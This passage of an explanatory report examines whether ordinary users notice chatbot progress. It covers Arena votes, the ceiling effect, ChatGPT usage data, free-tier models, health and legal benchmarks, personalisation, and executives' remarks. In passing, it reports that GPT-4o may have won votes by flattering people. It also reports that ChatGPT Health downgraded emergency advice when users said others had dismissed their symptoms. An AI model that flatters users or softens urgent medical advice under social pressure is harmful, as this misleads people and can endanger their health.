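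One reason to be careful with these votes is that people may reward an answer for its style or tone. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, introduced a way to adjust the ratings for an answer's length and its use of headings, bold type and lists. That adjustment does not cover flattery, and OpenAI had just trained GPT-5 to flatter less. Some of GPT-4o's votes may therefore have come from telling people what they wanted to hear. If so, the tie would understate how good GPT-5's answers were.

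Voters may also be unable to recognise a better answer. Wildeford compared them to people who can't tell a $5 wine from a $500 one, and argued that current models were all so good that a typical user's requests wouldn't show the differences between them. If he is right, the votes are a poor measure of what the models can do but still a good measure of what ordinary users notice, so his criticism supports Bosworth's remark about everyday users.

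All these scores are now out of date. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked high-reasoning GPT-5 113th of 427 models and the original GPT-4 307th. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1527 points. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scores 161.3 on Epoch AI's newer index, compared with 150.5 for GPT-5 Pro.

### How far the example supports the claim

The poor launch explains much of the anger in August 2025, but not the blind votes. Voters did not know which model they were judging, so the failed router, the missing models and the inflated expectations had no effect on their choice. They still saw no improvement over the GPT-4o of March 2025. A smoother launch would have improved the mood and led to fewer articles about a plateau, but the vote would probably still have been a tie.

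That tie is the best evidence for The Decoder's paraphrase. On ordinary chatbot requests, OpenAI's new generation was no more popular than the product it replaced, although it moved ahead in mathematics and software. Mowshowitz rejected the idea of a plateau but came close to the same view, writing that intelligence was no longer an important limit for many users' purposes, because a simple question often has a correct answer and a better model can only get closer to it.

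Bosworth's example is a poor comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5, however, because those two models are far apart even on everyday requests, and further apart than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the same votes. "GPT-4o to GPT-5" would have been accurate, but a much more modest claim, since it covers a few months at one company. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released two months before Bosworth spoke in Davos, stood 52 points above high-reasoning GPT-5 in the February 2026 table, enough to win about 57% of comparisons. So voters could still tell when a chatbot's answers improved, and the pause they had seen with GPT-5 had already ended.

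## Why can a better model look the same on an easy question?

A better model often looks the same on an easy question because the older one already answered it correctly. When the newer model makes fewer mistakes, a person has to ask many questions to notice. Most ChatGPT users also get a weaker model than the one in the news, and some of a new model's abilities appear only when people change how they ask.

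### The ceiling effect

OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (August 2026) shows two models' answers to someone in San Francisco who wants to cycle to the beach after work without getting soaked. The older model, GPT-5.5 Instant, said the rider would probably stay dry and listed details about wind, temperature and fog. The newer one, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the same advice in fewer words. OpenAI reasonably considered the second answer stronger because it was more direct, but a cyclist following either one would have gone to the beach with a light jacket.

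Test theory, the study of how exams measure ability, has a simple formula for such cases. It places the ability of whoever takes the test and the difficulty of each question on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer then depends only on the distance between the two:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The formula has the same shape as the one for blind votes on Arena, with the question in place of the rival model.

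The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula. They cover four generations of a model, each 2 points more able than the last, on an easy question (difficulty −3) and a hard one (difficulty 2).

| Model's ability | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 73.1% | 1.8% |
| 0 | 95.3% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 88.1% |

When ability rises from 0 to 2, the chance of success rises by 4 percentage points on the easy question and 38 on the hard one. The gains on the easy question also shrink from one generation to the next, from 22 points to 4 and then to less than 1, although the model improves by the same amount each time. This is the ceiling effect, in which measurable gains shrink when models already do nearly all the tasks in a set well. It produces the pattern in The Decoder's paraphrase of Bosworth even when models keep improving at the same rate.

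Whether the gain on the easy question is small depends on the measure. Between abilities 0 and 2, the share of correct answers rises only from 95.3% to 99.3%, but the share of wrong answers falls from 4.7% to 0.7%, about a seventh as many. The odds of a correct answer rise about 7.4-fold on both questions, from 20:1 to 148:1 on the easy one and from roughly 1:7 to 1:1 on the hard one.

Progress is also hard to see on very hard questions. On a question with a difficulty of 8, the same improvement would raise the chance of success from 0.03% to 0.25%, and almost anyone who tried it on both models would see both fail. People see the most progress on questions that the older model got right about half the time or less and that the newer one can just about answer.

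The formula assumes that there is one kind of ability and that every answer is either right or wrong. Real models are better at some tasks than others, and some requests have no single correct answer. A model that already gives the right boiling time for an egg can still get better at writing a wedding speech. Models also have room to improve on some ordinary requests. GPT-5 still failed about three in ten of the long conversations in the MultiChallenge test.

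### How many questions it takes to notice

Suppose that someone uses the older model for a while, then the newer one, and counts the correct answers from each. Statisticians have a standard formula for the number of questions, n, that this person must put to each model before the difference is likely to stand out from luck:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two models' chances of success are p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

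To detect the gain from ability 0 to ability 2, a person would need to ask each model about 245 easy questions, but only about 20 hard ones. At five questions a day, that would take 49 days per model with easy questions and 4 days with hard ones. Over the 49 days of easy questions, the older model would make about 12 mistakes and the newer one about 2.

Even this calculation is optimistic, since it assumes that the person recognises every mistake, and hardly anyone keeps score. Someone who caught only half of the mistakes would need about 500 easy questions per model, or 100 days.

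Blind votes have a similar problem. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, both will answer the easy question correctly in about 95% of comparisons, and voters can choose only by tone, length or layout. A tie on such questions is weak evidence that the models are equally reliable.

Counting questions this way ignores how serious each mistake is. One wrong dose of medicine for a child can outweigh the benefit of hundreds of good recipes. For a parent who relies on the answer, a fall in the error rate from 4.7% to 0.7% is a large improvement, even if they never notice it. Rare mistakes also add up when a task has many steps. If an agent has to get 20 easy steps right in a row, the older model in the example would succeed 38% of the time and the newer one 87%.

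Judging by OpenAI's figures, such errors were still common enough in 2026 to be worth reducing. OpenAI ran an internal test with financial, medical and legal requests and counted the answers with a factual mistake. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model for the free tier, gave about 62% fewer such answers than GPT-5.5 Instant, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave 68% fewer. The announcement does not give the error rates, so it is hard to say what a user would have seen. If one in 20 of GPT-5.5 Instant's answers had contained an error, a person would have needed to ask each model about 540 such questions to detect the improvement with Luna. If it had been one in five, about 120 would have been enough.

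Users miss many of these errors but catch some, and OpenAI tests its models on requests where users have reported a factual mistake. GPT-6.2, which came to ChatGPT in November 2026, made things up much less often than its predecessor on those requests, according to *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (Schock, 2026), a German summary of OpenAI's technical report. The two models had about the same error rate on other factual questions and on difficult medical, legal and financial ones. OpenAI conceded that none of these tests measure how often mistakes occur in daily use.

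Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that some users disliked the new model anyway, calling GPT-6.2 inferior to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to retire. Such complaints are weak evidence of how most users felt, but they fit the earlier backlash over GPT-4o, when people reacted strongly to a change in manner and gave much less attention to a drop in factual errors.

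The ceiling effect explains why gains on everyday questions become harder to see, which is a narrower claim than The Decoder's headline. The value of those gains depends on how serious the remaining mistakes are, and neither account of Bosworth's remarks covers that.

### What people ask

How often a better model has no room to improve on an answer depends on what people ask. The largest public study of what they ask is a September 2025 working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard. It draws on 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. An AI model sorted the messages by type, and the researchers compared its labels with those of human readers.

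Nearly 80% of messages sought practical guidance, help with writing, or information. Practical guidance covers tutoring, how-to advice, health and fitness, and ideas for creative projects. Writing includes a lot of editing and translation of text that the user supplies. Seeking information, which Deming called "basically the same thing as Google search", grew from 14% to 24% of messages between July 2024 and July 2025 (Harvard Gazette, 2025).

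OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular data series called Signals. *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) and *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reported the shares in October.

| Type of request | 2025 study, whole sample | Signals, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
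| Practical guidance | 28.3% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | 21.3% | about 20% |
| Programming or coding help | 4.2% | 4.6% |

The columns are not strictly comparable because Signals samples evenly from all messages, while the 2025 study first picked conversations and then one message from each, as OpenAI's *Data download* explains. The last row therefore does not mean that coding help grew. Its share fell within the Signals series.

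Use outside work has grown much faster than use for work. The share of work requests in consumer accounts fell from 51.6% to 32.2%, according to *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026). Part of the reason may be that demanding work has moved elsewhere. Signals excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, so OpenAI warns that it probably understates business and technical use.

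These figures support Bosworth's remark in one respect. Models have improved most in mathematics, coding and science, but coding makes up less than 5% of what consumers ask ChatGPT about. A typical user would rarely have noticed the improvement that raised benchmark scores most, because they seldom asked the kind of question it affected.

But requests of the same type can vary widely in difficulty. A request for tutoring may concern long division or quantum mechanics, and both count as practical guidance. A health question may be about sore muscles or about whether two medicines are safe together. So the shares don't show how many everyday questions the models of 2025 already answered well, and Bosworth's remark depends on that number.

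People also change what they ask as models change. After OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, multimedia requests rose to 7.8% of messages, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Someone who compared only the answers to old questions would miss improvements that lead people to make new kinds of requests.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) adds that six months after joining, people were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many different tasks. A running total of tasks tried can never fall, so the rise in daily messages is better evidence that people were finding more to do with the product, but it doesn't show that they were asking harder questions.

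### What the free tier provides

Most people never switch from the best old model to the best new one, so a comparison of the two doesn't describe the upgrade they get. Wildeford estimated that only 12 to 14 million people were paying for ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out. Everyone else used the default model OpenAI had chosen for the free tier.

Before GPT-5, subscribers who wanted a reasoning model had to pick it from a menu. On any given day, 7% of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users used one, according to figures from Sam Altman that Willison (2025) quoted. Free users had little access to these models, but Plus subscribers were paying for them. Within days of GPT-5's launch, the shares had risen to 24% of Plus subscribers and 7% of free users.

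Most of this increase probably came from the router. It sent a request to the reasoning model if the request seemed complex, needed certain tools, or included a phrase like "think hard about this". OpenAI also trained the router on records of when users switched models by hand and which answers they preferred. The new figures therefore include people who did not know they were using a reasoning model. They are also daily figures, so the share who used one at least once a month would be higher.

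The arrangement lasted four months for free users. On 11 December 2025 OpenAI stopped the automatic switching for them and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the change to cost and commented that the company was betting people wouldn't notice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* said the likelier reason was that reasoning models can take several minutes and most users do not want to wait. These are the outlets' own explanations, and both could be true.

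When Bosworth spoke in Davos less than six weeks later, free ChatGPT users no longer got the stronger model automatically when they asked a complicated question, such as one about a lease. This made no difference to a request for a pancake recipe, but it may have made a large difference to the lease question, because on difficult tests switching to a reasoning mode had brought bigger gains than moving from o3 to GPT-5.

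During 2026, free users got newer models quickly, but usually smaller ones. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default for everyone in May. In August, free and Go users moved to GPT-5.6 Luna, with unlimited text chats and a "Think" button for harder questions. Plus and Pro subscribers got the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and a slider to set its thinking time.

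In *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, The Decoder doubted that such controls help, since users had largely ignored the earlier menu. It also warned that smaller models generally make more mistakes. OpenAI's own test supports the warning, though the gap is modest. Its percentages imply that faulty answers were about a fifth more common with Luna than with Sol. Luna was still clearly better than the default it replaced.

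The same division continued in the autumn. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6 reached paying subscribers on 7 October and began reaching free users a day later. Plus and higher plans got GPT-6 Sol, while Free and Go got GPT-6 Luna. In late November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 only to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise accounts. Schock noted that OpenAI had given no date for other accounts.

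A weaker default model makes progress harder to notice, on top of the ceiling effect. In the illustrative example, suppose the best model rises from 0 to 2 but the free one rises only from 0 to 1. The free user's chance of a correct answer to the easy question then goes from 95.3% to 98.2%. Detecting that change takes about 570 questions per model, compared with 245 for the best model's improvement. A user who asks five questions a day would need nearly four months with each model, and by then the company may well have replaced the model again.

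### How people ask

Even with the best model, a person who types the same requests as before may not get all of its improvement. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured this with image generators, which turn a written description, or prompt, into a picture.

In December 2023, the researchers recruited 2,059 people online, of whom 1,893 completed the task properly. Each participant saw one of 15 target images and had 25 minutes to reproduce it as closely as they could, making at least ten attempts. The researchers randomly assigned each person OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote every prompt. Participants did not know which one they had. Each earned $4, and the top fifth earned another $8.

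The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and using a neural network to measure how closely each image resembled the target. People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2, a modest gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24% longer.

The researchers then separated the model's contribution from the users'. When they ran prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3 unchanged, the score rose by 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain. Prompts that other participants had written for DALL-E 3 scored a further 0.0079 higher, which accounts for nearly all the rest. These better prompts had no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, so the extra detail helped only when the model could use it.

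Someone who upgraded but kept their old prompts would thus have got about half of the improvement. The estimate for the other half, which came from users changing their prompts, is less certain and is based on one upgrade of one kind of model. The participants were also paid, and they could see the target, compare each attempt with it and try again. A person who asks a chatbot for a fact usually asks once and has nothing to compare the answer with. For the simplest questions, there is also little to adapt, since rewording a question about how long to boil an egg won't improve the answer. The result applies better to requests such as a travel plan or a difficult letter, where a newer model can use details that an older one would have ignored.

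Software did not easily write better prompts for users. GPT-4's hidden rewriting of their prompts erased 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3, because it often added details or slightly changed what they had asked for.

Jahani and colleagues also found that the better model by itself helped weaker performers more than stronger ones. They attributed this to diminishing returns for people who were already close to the best possible score. In their theory, the quality of a result is 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is the effort the user puts into the prompt, so quality approaches a maximum of 1.

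They conclude from this formula that a better model encourages people to put in more effort. That holds only while capacity multiplied by skill is less than about 2.7 times the cost of a unit of effort. Above that point, the formula predicts that people with a better model will try less, because a short prompt already gets them most of what they want. Ordinary users may well see some of the progress as good answers to carelessly typed questions, which a comparison of old and new answers to the same careful question would miss.

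## Did law, health and personalisation keep improving, as he said?

In 2026, AI models kept improving at medical and legal work, and chatbots could draw on more information about their users. But better models did not always help ordinary people make better medical decisions. In a randomised trial at Oxford, chatbots working alone could name the right condition almost every time, yet people who used them made no better decisions than people who relied on a web search or their own judgment.

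In The Decoder's paraphrase, Bosworth named legal analysis, health diagnostics and personalisation as the uses that still saw significant gains. The evidence is best for health, because OpenAI has run the same tests on successive models and researchers have studied how the public uses the models.

### How HealthBench grades an answer

OpenAI published HealthBench in 2025 because older medical tests did not resemble real conversations about health. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. Each conversation comes with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should include or avoid. The rubrics contain about 48,000 points, or nearly ten per conversation. An OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, checks each answer against its rubric.

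An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn. In an invented example, a parent asks about a baby with a fever. The rubric gives 8 points for urging the parent to see a doctor that day, 5 for asking the baby's age and 2 for plain language, and takes away 9 for suggesting aspirin. An answer that urges a visit in plain language but never asks the baby's age earns 10 of 15 points, or 67%. If it also suggests aspirin, it earns 1 point, or 7%.

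Long answers have an advantage under this system because they have more chances to mention something on the list. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company therefore adjusts scores for length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points, and a shorter one gains some. On HealthBench Professional, a newer test of questions that clinicians ask, the penalty is 1.47 points for every extra 500 characters. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the adjustment lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

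### Health scores in 2026

The table shows length-adjusted scores out of 100 for four OpenAI models from 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna is the smaller model that free users received in August.

| Model | HealthBench Professional | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 | 56.5 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 | 55.8 | 32.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 57.0 | 33.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 58.3 | 36.6 |

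From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, the score rose by 12.9 points on the clinicians' test but only 1.8 on the general one. Scores on the general test had previously risen much faster, with the best models doubling their average within a year, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field. So even within health, models kept making large gains on specialised questions after their gains on general ones had nearly stopped.

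That may be weaker support for Bosworth than it looks. Models that score 58 could still have room to improve, but OpenAI believes that the general test is approaching a "noise ceiling", the level at which differences in score have more to do with flaws in the grading than with the quality of the answers, so the test may no longer register improvements. GPT-6 Astra did gain 5.1 points over GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations from the same benchmark.

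An average score can also hide dangerous answers. The 2025 survey reported that scores fell by a third when testers looked at the models' worst performance, and that models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

Rival companies' models improved too. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 on HealthBench Professional, and doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. By September, Claude Opus 5 had reached 56.4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.1, lower than the earlier Fable 5's 60.9. OpenAI wrote the test, ran the Claude models itself and used one of its own models to grade them, so the comparison between companies is less reliable than the trend within each one.

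Free users shared in some of this progress. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the free default, performed about as well as the company's best reasoning models on its hardest health tests. OpenAI also had one group of physicians write answers to typical health questions, and a second group, comparing these with the models' answers, rated GPT-5.5 Instant's higher than the physicians'. In real health conversations, automatic monitors flagged a possible factual problem in 71% fewer responses than two months earlier. OpenAI did not give the rate itself, so the starting rate could have been one answer in ten or one in a thousand.

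### The Oxford trial

All of these tests grade what a model writes, whereas researchers at Oxford tested what people do with it. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 online participants, selected to match the demographics of British adults. Doctors wrote detailed scenarios for the trial, including a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out with friends and a new mother who constantly feels breathless and exhausted.

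Each participant had to decide what might be wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. Some used a chatbot, while a control group used whatever they would normally rely on, such as a search engine or their own judgment. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), a paper on how to test medical chatbots, the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios on their own, but participants using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. These participants also made no better decisions than the control group.

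Bean and colleagues found that people often did not know which details to give the models. The models' answers changed a lot with small changes in wording, and they mixed good and bad advice in ways that users struggled to tell apart. Nature Asia (2026) reported that the researchers read 30 of the conversations and saw participants leaving out or misstating facts and models sometimes giving false information. AFP blamed only the chatbots in its headline, *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026).

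A model that knew every condition in the scenarios would have scored only about 5 percentage points higher when tested alone. Scores fell by at least 60 points when users consulted the models. Ordinary users therefore still had a great deal to gain, but mostly from models that asked better questions and gave clearer advice, rather than from models with more medical knowledge.

The trial has limits as evidence about 2026. Other researchers were citing its results in 2025, so it did not test models released in 2026. The participants also acted out illnesses from written scenarios, so they had to look up details that a real patient would know, such as when a headache began and how bad it was.

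### Chatbots that ask the questions

Google researchers avoided the second problem by studying people who had symptoms themselves. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) recruited 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app between June 2025 and April 2026 and randomly assigned them to five versions of a chatbot. The basic version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before suggesting possible causes. Two followed the questions medical students learn to ask, and two chose their own questions.

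The researchers then compared the chatbot's suggestions with the diagnoses participants said they had received from a clinician. An answer counted as correct if the diagnosis was among the chatbot's first five suggestions. On average, the interviewing versions were 27.6% more accurate than the basic one. The standard medical questions led to a correct answer in 77.5% of cases and the chatbot's own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

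Breda and colleagues gave the five versions different instructions, not newer models. The basic version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already old by 2026. So better instructions alone produced an improvement that could have helped an ordinary user.

The chatbot also did better than doctors who read the same conversations, but those doctors could not ask their own questions or examine anyone. The 77.5% figure is not comparable with the 34.5% at Oxford, because Breda and colleagues counted the chatbot's five best guesses, while Bean and colleagues counted what people themselves concluded. People may not go to hospital if the correct diagnosis is only fourth on a list.

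A smaller Google study supports the same conclusion. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 802 American adults to one of two chatbots before a doctor's appointment. Both used the same model, but one helped more because it followed a set procedure in which it asked about the problem, explained what to expect and drew up a list of questions for the doctor. The clinicians' ratings of the conversations did not correlate significantly with the participants' own. Patients may therefore miss a real improvement, or like a conversation that a doctor would rate poorly.

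Emergencies remained a weak point. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, underestimated more than half of the emergencies, advising patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they should have gone to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, if the user said that family or friends had played down the symptoms.

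OpenAI said in June that GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs than older models and asked for missing information more often. Both improvements are important, but OpenAI's physicians were judging written answers, so their ratings cannot show whether users made better decisions than the people in the Oxford trial.

### Legal work

The evidence for law is thinner, and much of it comes from companies that sell the technology. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it quoted Niko Grupen, head of applied research at Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Grupen called the model "a significant quality improvement over GPT‑5.6 Sol across complex legal tasks". He said it was better at noticing assumptions that nothing in the file supported and at turning gaps into specific points for drafting. Grupen knows the work, but OpenAI chose the quotation for its own launch.

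Two months later OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had set new highs on legal benchmarks, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). One of the tests, Harvey LAB-AA, consists of legal assignments, which are closer to a lawyer's job than exam questions because a model has to produce a piece of work instead of choosing an answer.

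Factual reliability did not clearly improve at the same time. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT had about the same error rate as its predecessor on difficult legal questions. The two results may concern different versions of the model, and they measure different things. A memo can be better organised and more thorough but contain just as many mistakes, and a lawyer still has to check it.

Bosworth was probably right that legal analysis kept improving, but it is less clear how much this helps people who are not lawyers. A lawyer knows that the date on a notice to leave may decide a case, but a tenant may not think to mention it, just as people in the Oxford trial left out important symptoms.

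### Personalisation

Personalisation usually works through software around the model, which adds information about the user to each request without changing the model itself. Some of this information comes from stored memory, which consists of short notes the chatbot has saved, such as "allergic to penicillin". The software may also search the user's past conversations for relevant passages, or fetch data from a connected app such as a calendar or fitness tracker. The model then has to use only the information that matters to the request.

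Newer models are better at finding the right detail in a long record. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a model must reproduce one of eight similar items hidden in a long conversation. On conversations of roughly 500,000 to a million tokens, the length of several novels, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%. On conversations about half as long, the score rose from 91.5% to 100%.

A chatbot must also judge whether a detail it has found is relevant. It should not bring up a user's divorce when they ask for a restaurant, for example. The MultiChallenge test of long conversations comes closer to measuring this judgement. A more direct test would give a chatbot the same request with and without access to a person's history, then ask that person which answer was more useful.

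Much of the progress in 2026 came from giving chatbots more information. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health two weeks before Bosworth spoke (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026) and opened it to adults across the United States in July. Users can connect their medical records and Apple Health, the app that stores health data on iPhones (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Someone asking about a cholesterol result can then learn whether it has risen since last year. An older model could make the same comparison if it had both numbers, so this gain for everyday users does not depend on a new generation of models.

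Connected records might also help with part of the problem that Bean and colleagues found, since users would no longer have to remember every diagnosis and prescription, but they would still have to describe new symptoms.

Personalisation carries a privacy risk. Users decide what to connect, but a chatbot that holds someone's medical history, daily movements and private worries can expose far more about them if an outsider gets into the account. Outdated records can also do harm, because the chatbot may base its advice on a condition that a doctor has since ruled out, without the user realising.

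### Should companies train on users' conversations?

At Axios House, Bosworth defended training AI models on personal data. This goes further than personalisation, which uses a person's information to answer that same person, because training changes the model for everyone. He argued that such training would give future consumers better answers and, according to Axios, called people's willingness to allow it a market test.

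The Oxford trial gives his argument some support. Bean and colleagues concluded that neither existing benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted how well real people would do with a chatbot. In real conversations, people describe things vaguely and omit details, unlike in a carefully written test. OpenAI already tests new models on conversations in which users have reported errors, after removing identifying details.

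But the benefit to future users does not settle who should decide. By the same reasoning, a hospital could hand over its patients' files without asking, because future patients would benefit. At the same Axios event, Meredith Kopit Levien, chief executive of the New York Times, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, made a related objection about journalism. She wanted a "fair-value exchange" in which AI companies could not simply take publishers' work to build competing products. People who type their symptoms into a chatbot do not have bargaining power comparable to a publisher's.

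Companies can also get realistic conversations by asking people for them. Breda and colleagues collected nearly 14,000 conversations from people who had agreed to take part in a study. Volunteers may differ from other users, and such a study costs more than keeping the conversations a company already has. Still, it shows that companies can learn from real users without training on everyone's data.

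A market test works only if consumers can judge what they give up and what they get. Nobody can tell how much one conversation improved a later model. In the study by Tan and colleagues, participants' ratings didn't match clinicians' ratings, which suggests that people may not recognise a better health answer. A parent who describes a child's rash is also sharing information about someone who cannot consent. Bosworth's argument is a good reason to ask people for permission to use their conversations, but a weak reason to use them by default and let people opt out.

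### Health as an everyday question

People often ask chatbots about their health, so the contrast between health diagnostics and everyday queries is hard to maintain. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's June announcement. In a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper introducing a test of chatbots' health advice, gives these figures. It also cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five concerned the user's own symptoms or a particular condition. Questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening and at night, when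 most doctors' surgeries are closed.

Personalisation can improve everyday answers too, since a recipe is more useful if the chatbot knows about a nut allergy.

Dastin's version of the remark, which focuses on how complex a question is, fits health better. Almost any recent model can explain what a normal temperature is, but working out why someone has been tired for three weeks depends on the chatbot's follow-up questions.

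Bosworth's company, Meta, soon treated health as a mass-market use. On 4 June 2026, Alexandr Wang told a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco that health would be the main thing setting Meta's next models apart. He called it "really critical as we scale these models out to billions", according to The News International's *Meta's chief AI officer says health will define its future models* (2026). Wang had a reason to choose health, which he named as the strongest area of Muse Spark, his laboratory's first model, while admitting that the model did not match Claude or ChatGPT overall. But his plan makes sense only if ordinary users can still gain a good deal from better health answers.

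## Who else said that ordinary users were seeing less of AI's progress, and who disagreed?

Bosworth's view that chatbots had little left to gain from better models was similar to a blunter remark Sam Altman of OpenAI had made in August 2025. Around the time of the Davos meeting, OpenAI and Microsoft argued instead that models could already do far more than most people asked of them. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at Davos that progress was fast and might soon speed up.

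Much of this sounds like disagreement, but the speakers were often answering different questions.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

An ordinary user might notice little progress for at least four reasons.

| Claim | What the user experiences | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Models have stopped improving | New versions are no better at anything | New research ideas |
| Models improve, but they already answer everyday questions well | The new answer is about as good as the old one | Little, unless the user brings harder tasks |
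| Models improve, but people don't use what they can do | The user asks simple things, or uses a weak version | Better habits, better default models |
| Models improve, but the products are too hard to use | Setting up the tool takes more effort than it saves | Better design |

The last three claims can all be true of the same person. Someone may get good recipes from a chatbot, not know that it could also compare their energy contracts, and have given up on an AI agent after trying for an hour to connect it to their calendar.

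Newport's plateau argument of August 2025 comes closest to the first claim, though even he expected post-training to bring gradual improvements. That month, the news site Futurism treated two of the claims as one. It wrote that GPT-5 seemed to confirm critics' suspicions of a plateau, at least partly, and quoted Altman's remarks on chatbots as a sign that he shared the concern. But Altman was talking about only one use of the models, and he was promising a better model soon.

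Bosworth's remarks at Davos fall under the second claim. According to both press accounts, he expected better models to keep helping with harder or more specialised questions.

### Altman on chat and "IQ"

Altman told reporters in the week after GPT-5's launch that the models "have already saturated the chat use case." He said they were "not going to get much better" and might even get worse. CNBC reported the remarks, and Newsio (2025) republished the report.

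Altman was probably speaking at the dinner described in Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, where OpenAI's executives took questions on the record from ten reporters. Platformer noted that such dinners are usually off the record and that the company was "clearly doing damage control" after a bad week. He therefore had a reason to lower expectations of the chatbot and turn attention to what would come next.

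It isn't clear what Altman meant by "worse". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shifts focus to GPT-6* sensibly suggested that OpenAI was now betting on agents that work through long tasks, and that such systems are not necessarily better at small talk. On that reading, the limit applied to conversation, and models could still improve a lot at other tasks. Altman also said that the next model's main advance would be memory of a user's preferences and habits, which is close to the personalisation that Bosworth exempted from his own remark.

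As a forecast, "not much better" was too pessimistic. Google released Gemini 3 Pro three months later, and voters on Arena preferred it to GPT-5.

Altman put the point differently in a December 2025 interview with Alex Kantrowitz: "The main thing consumers want right now is not more IQ." He added that businesses still wanted more. By IQ he meant a model's raw problem-solving ability. Kantrowitz, in *I Spoke With Sam Altman*, summarised this as consumers being satisfied with the intelligence of today's chatbots. That goes slightly further than the quotation, since people can want something else first and still have use for a smarter model. In the same interview, Altman promised models with "significant gains" over GPT-5.2 in the first quarter of 2026 and said his goal was a model "that everybody likes much better", so he still expected consumers to notice improvements, but of a different kind.

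### The capability overhang

OpenAI made the third claim at length in January 2026, using the term "capability overhang". Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines this as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them.

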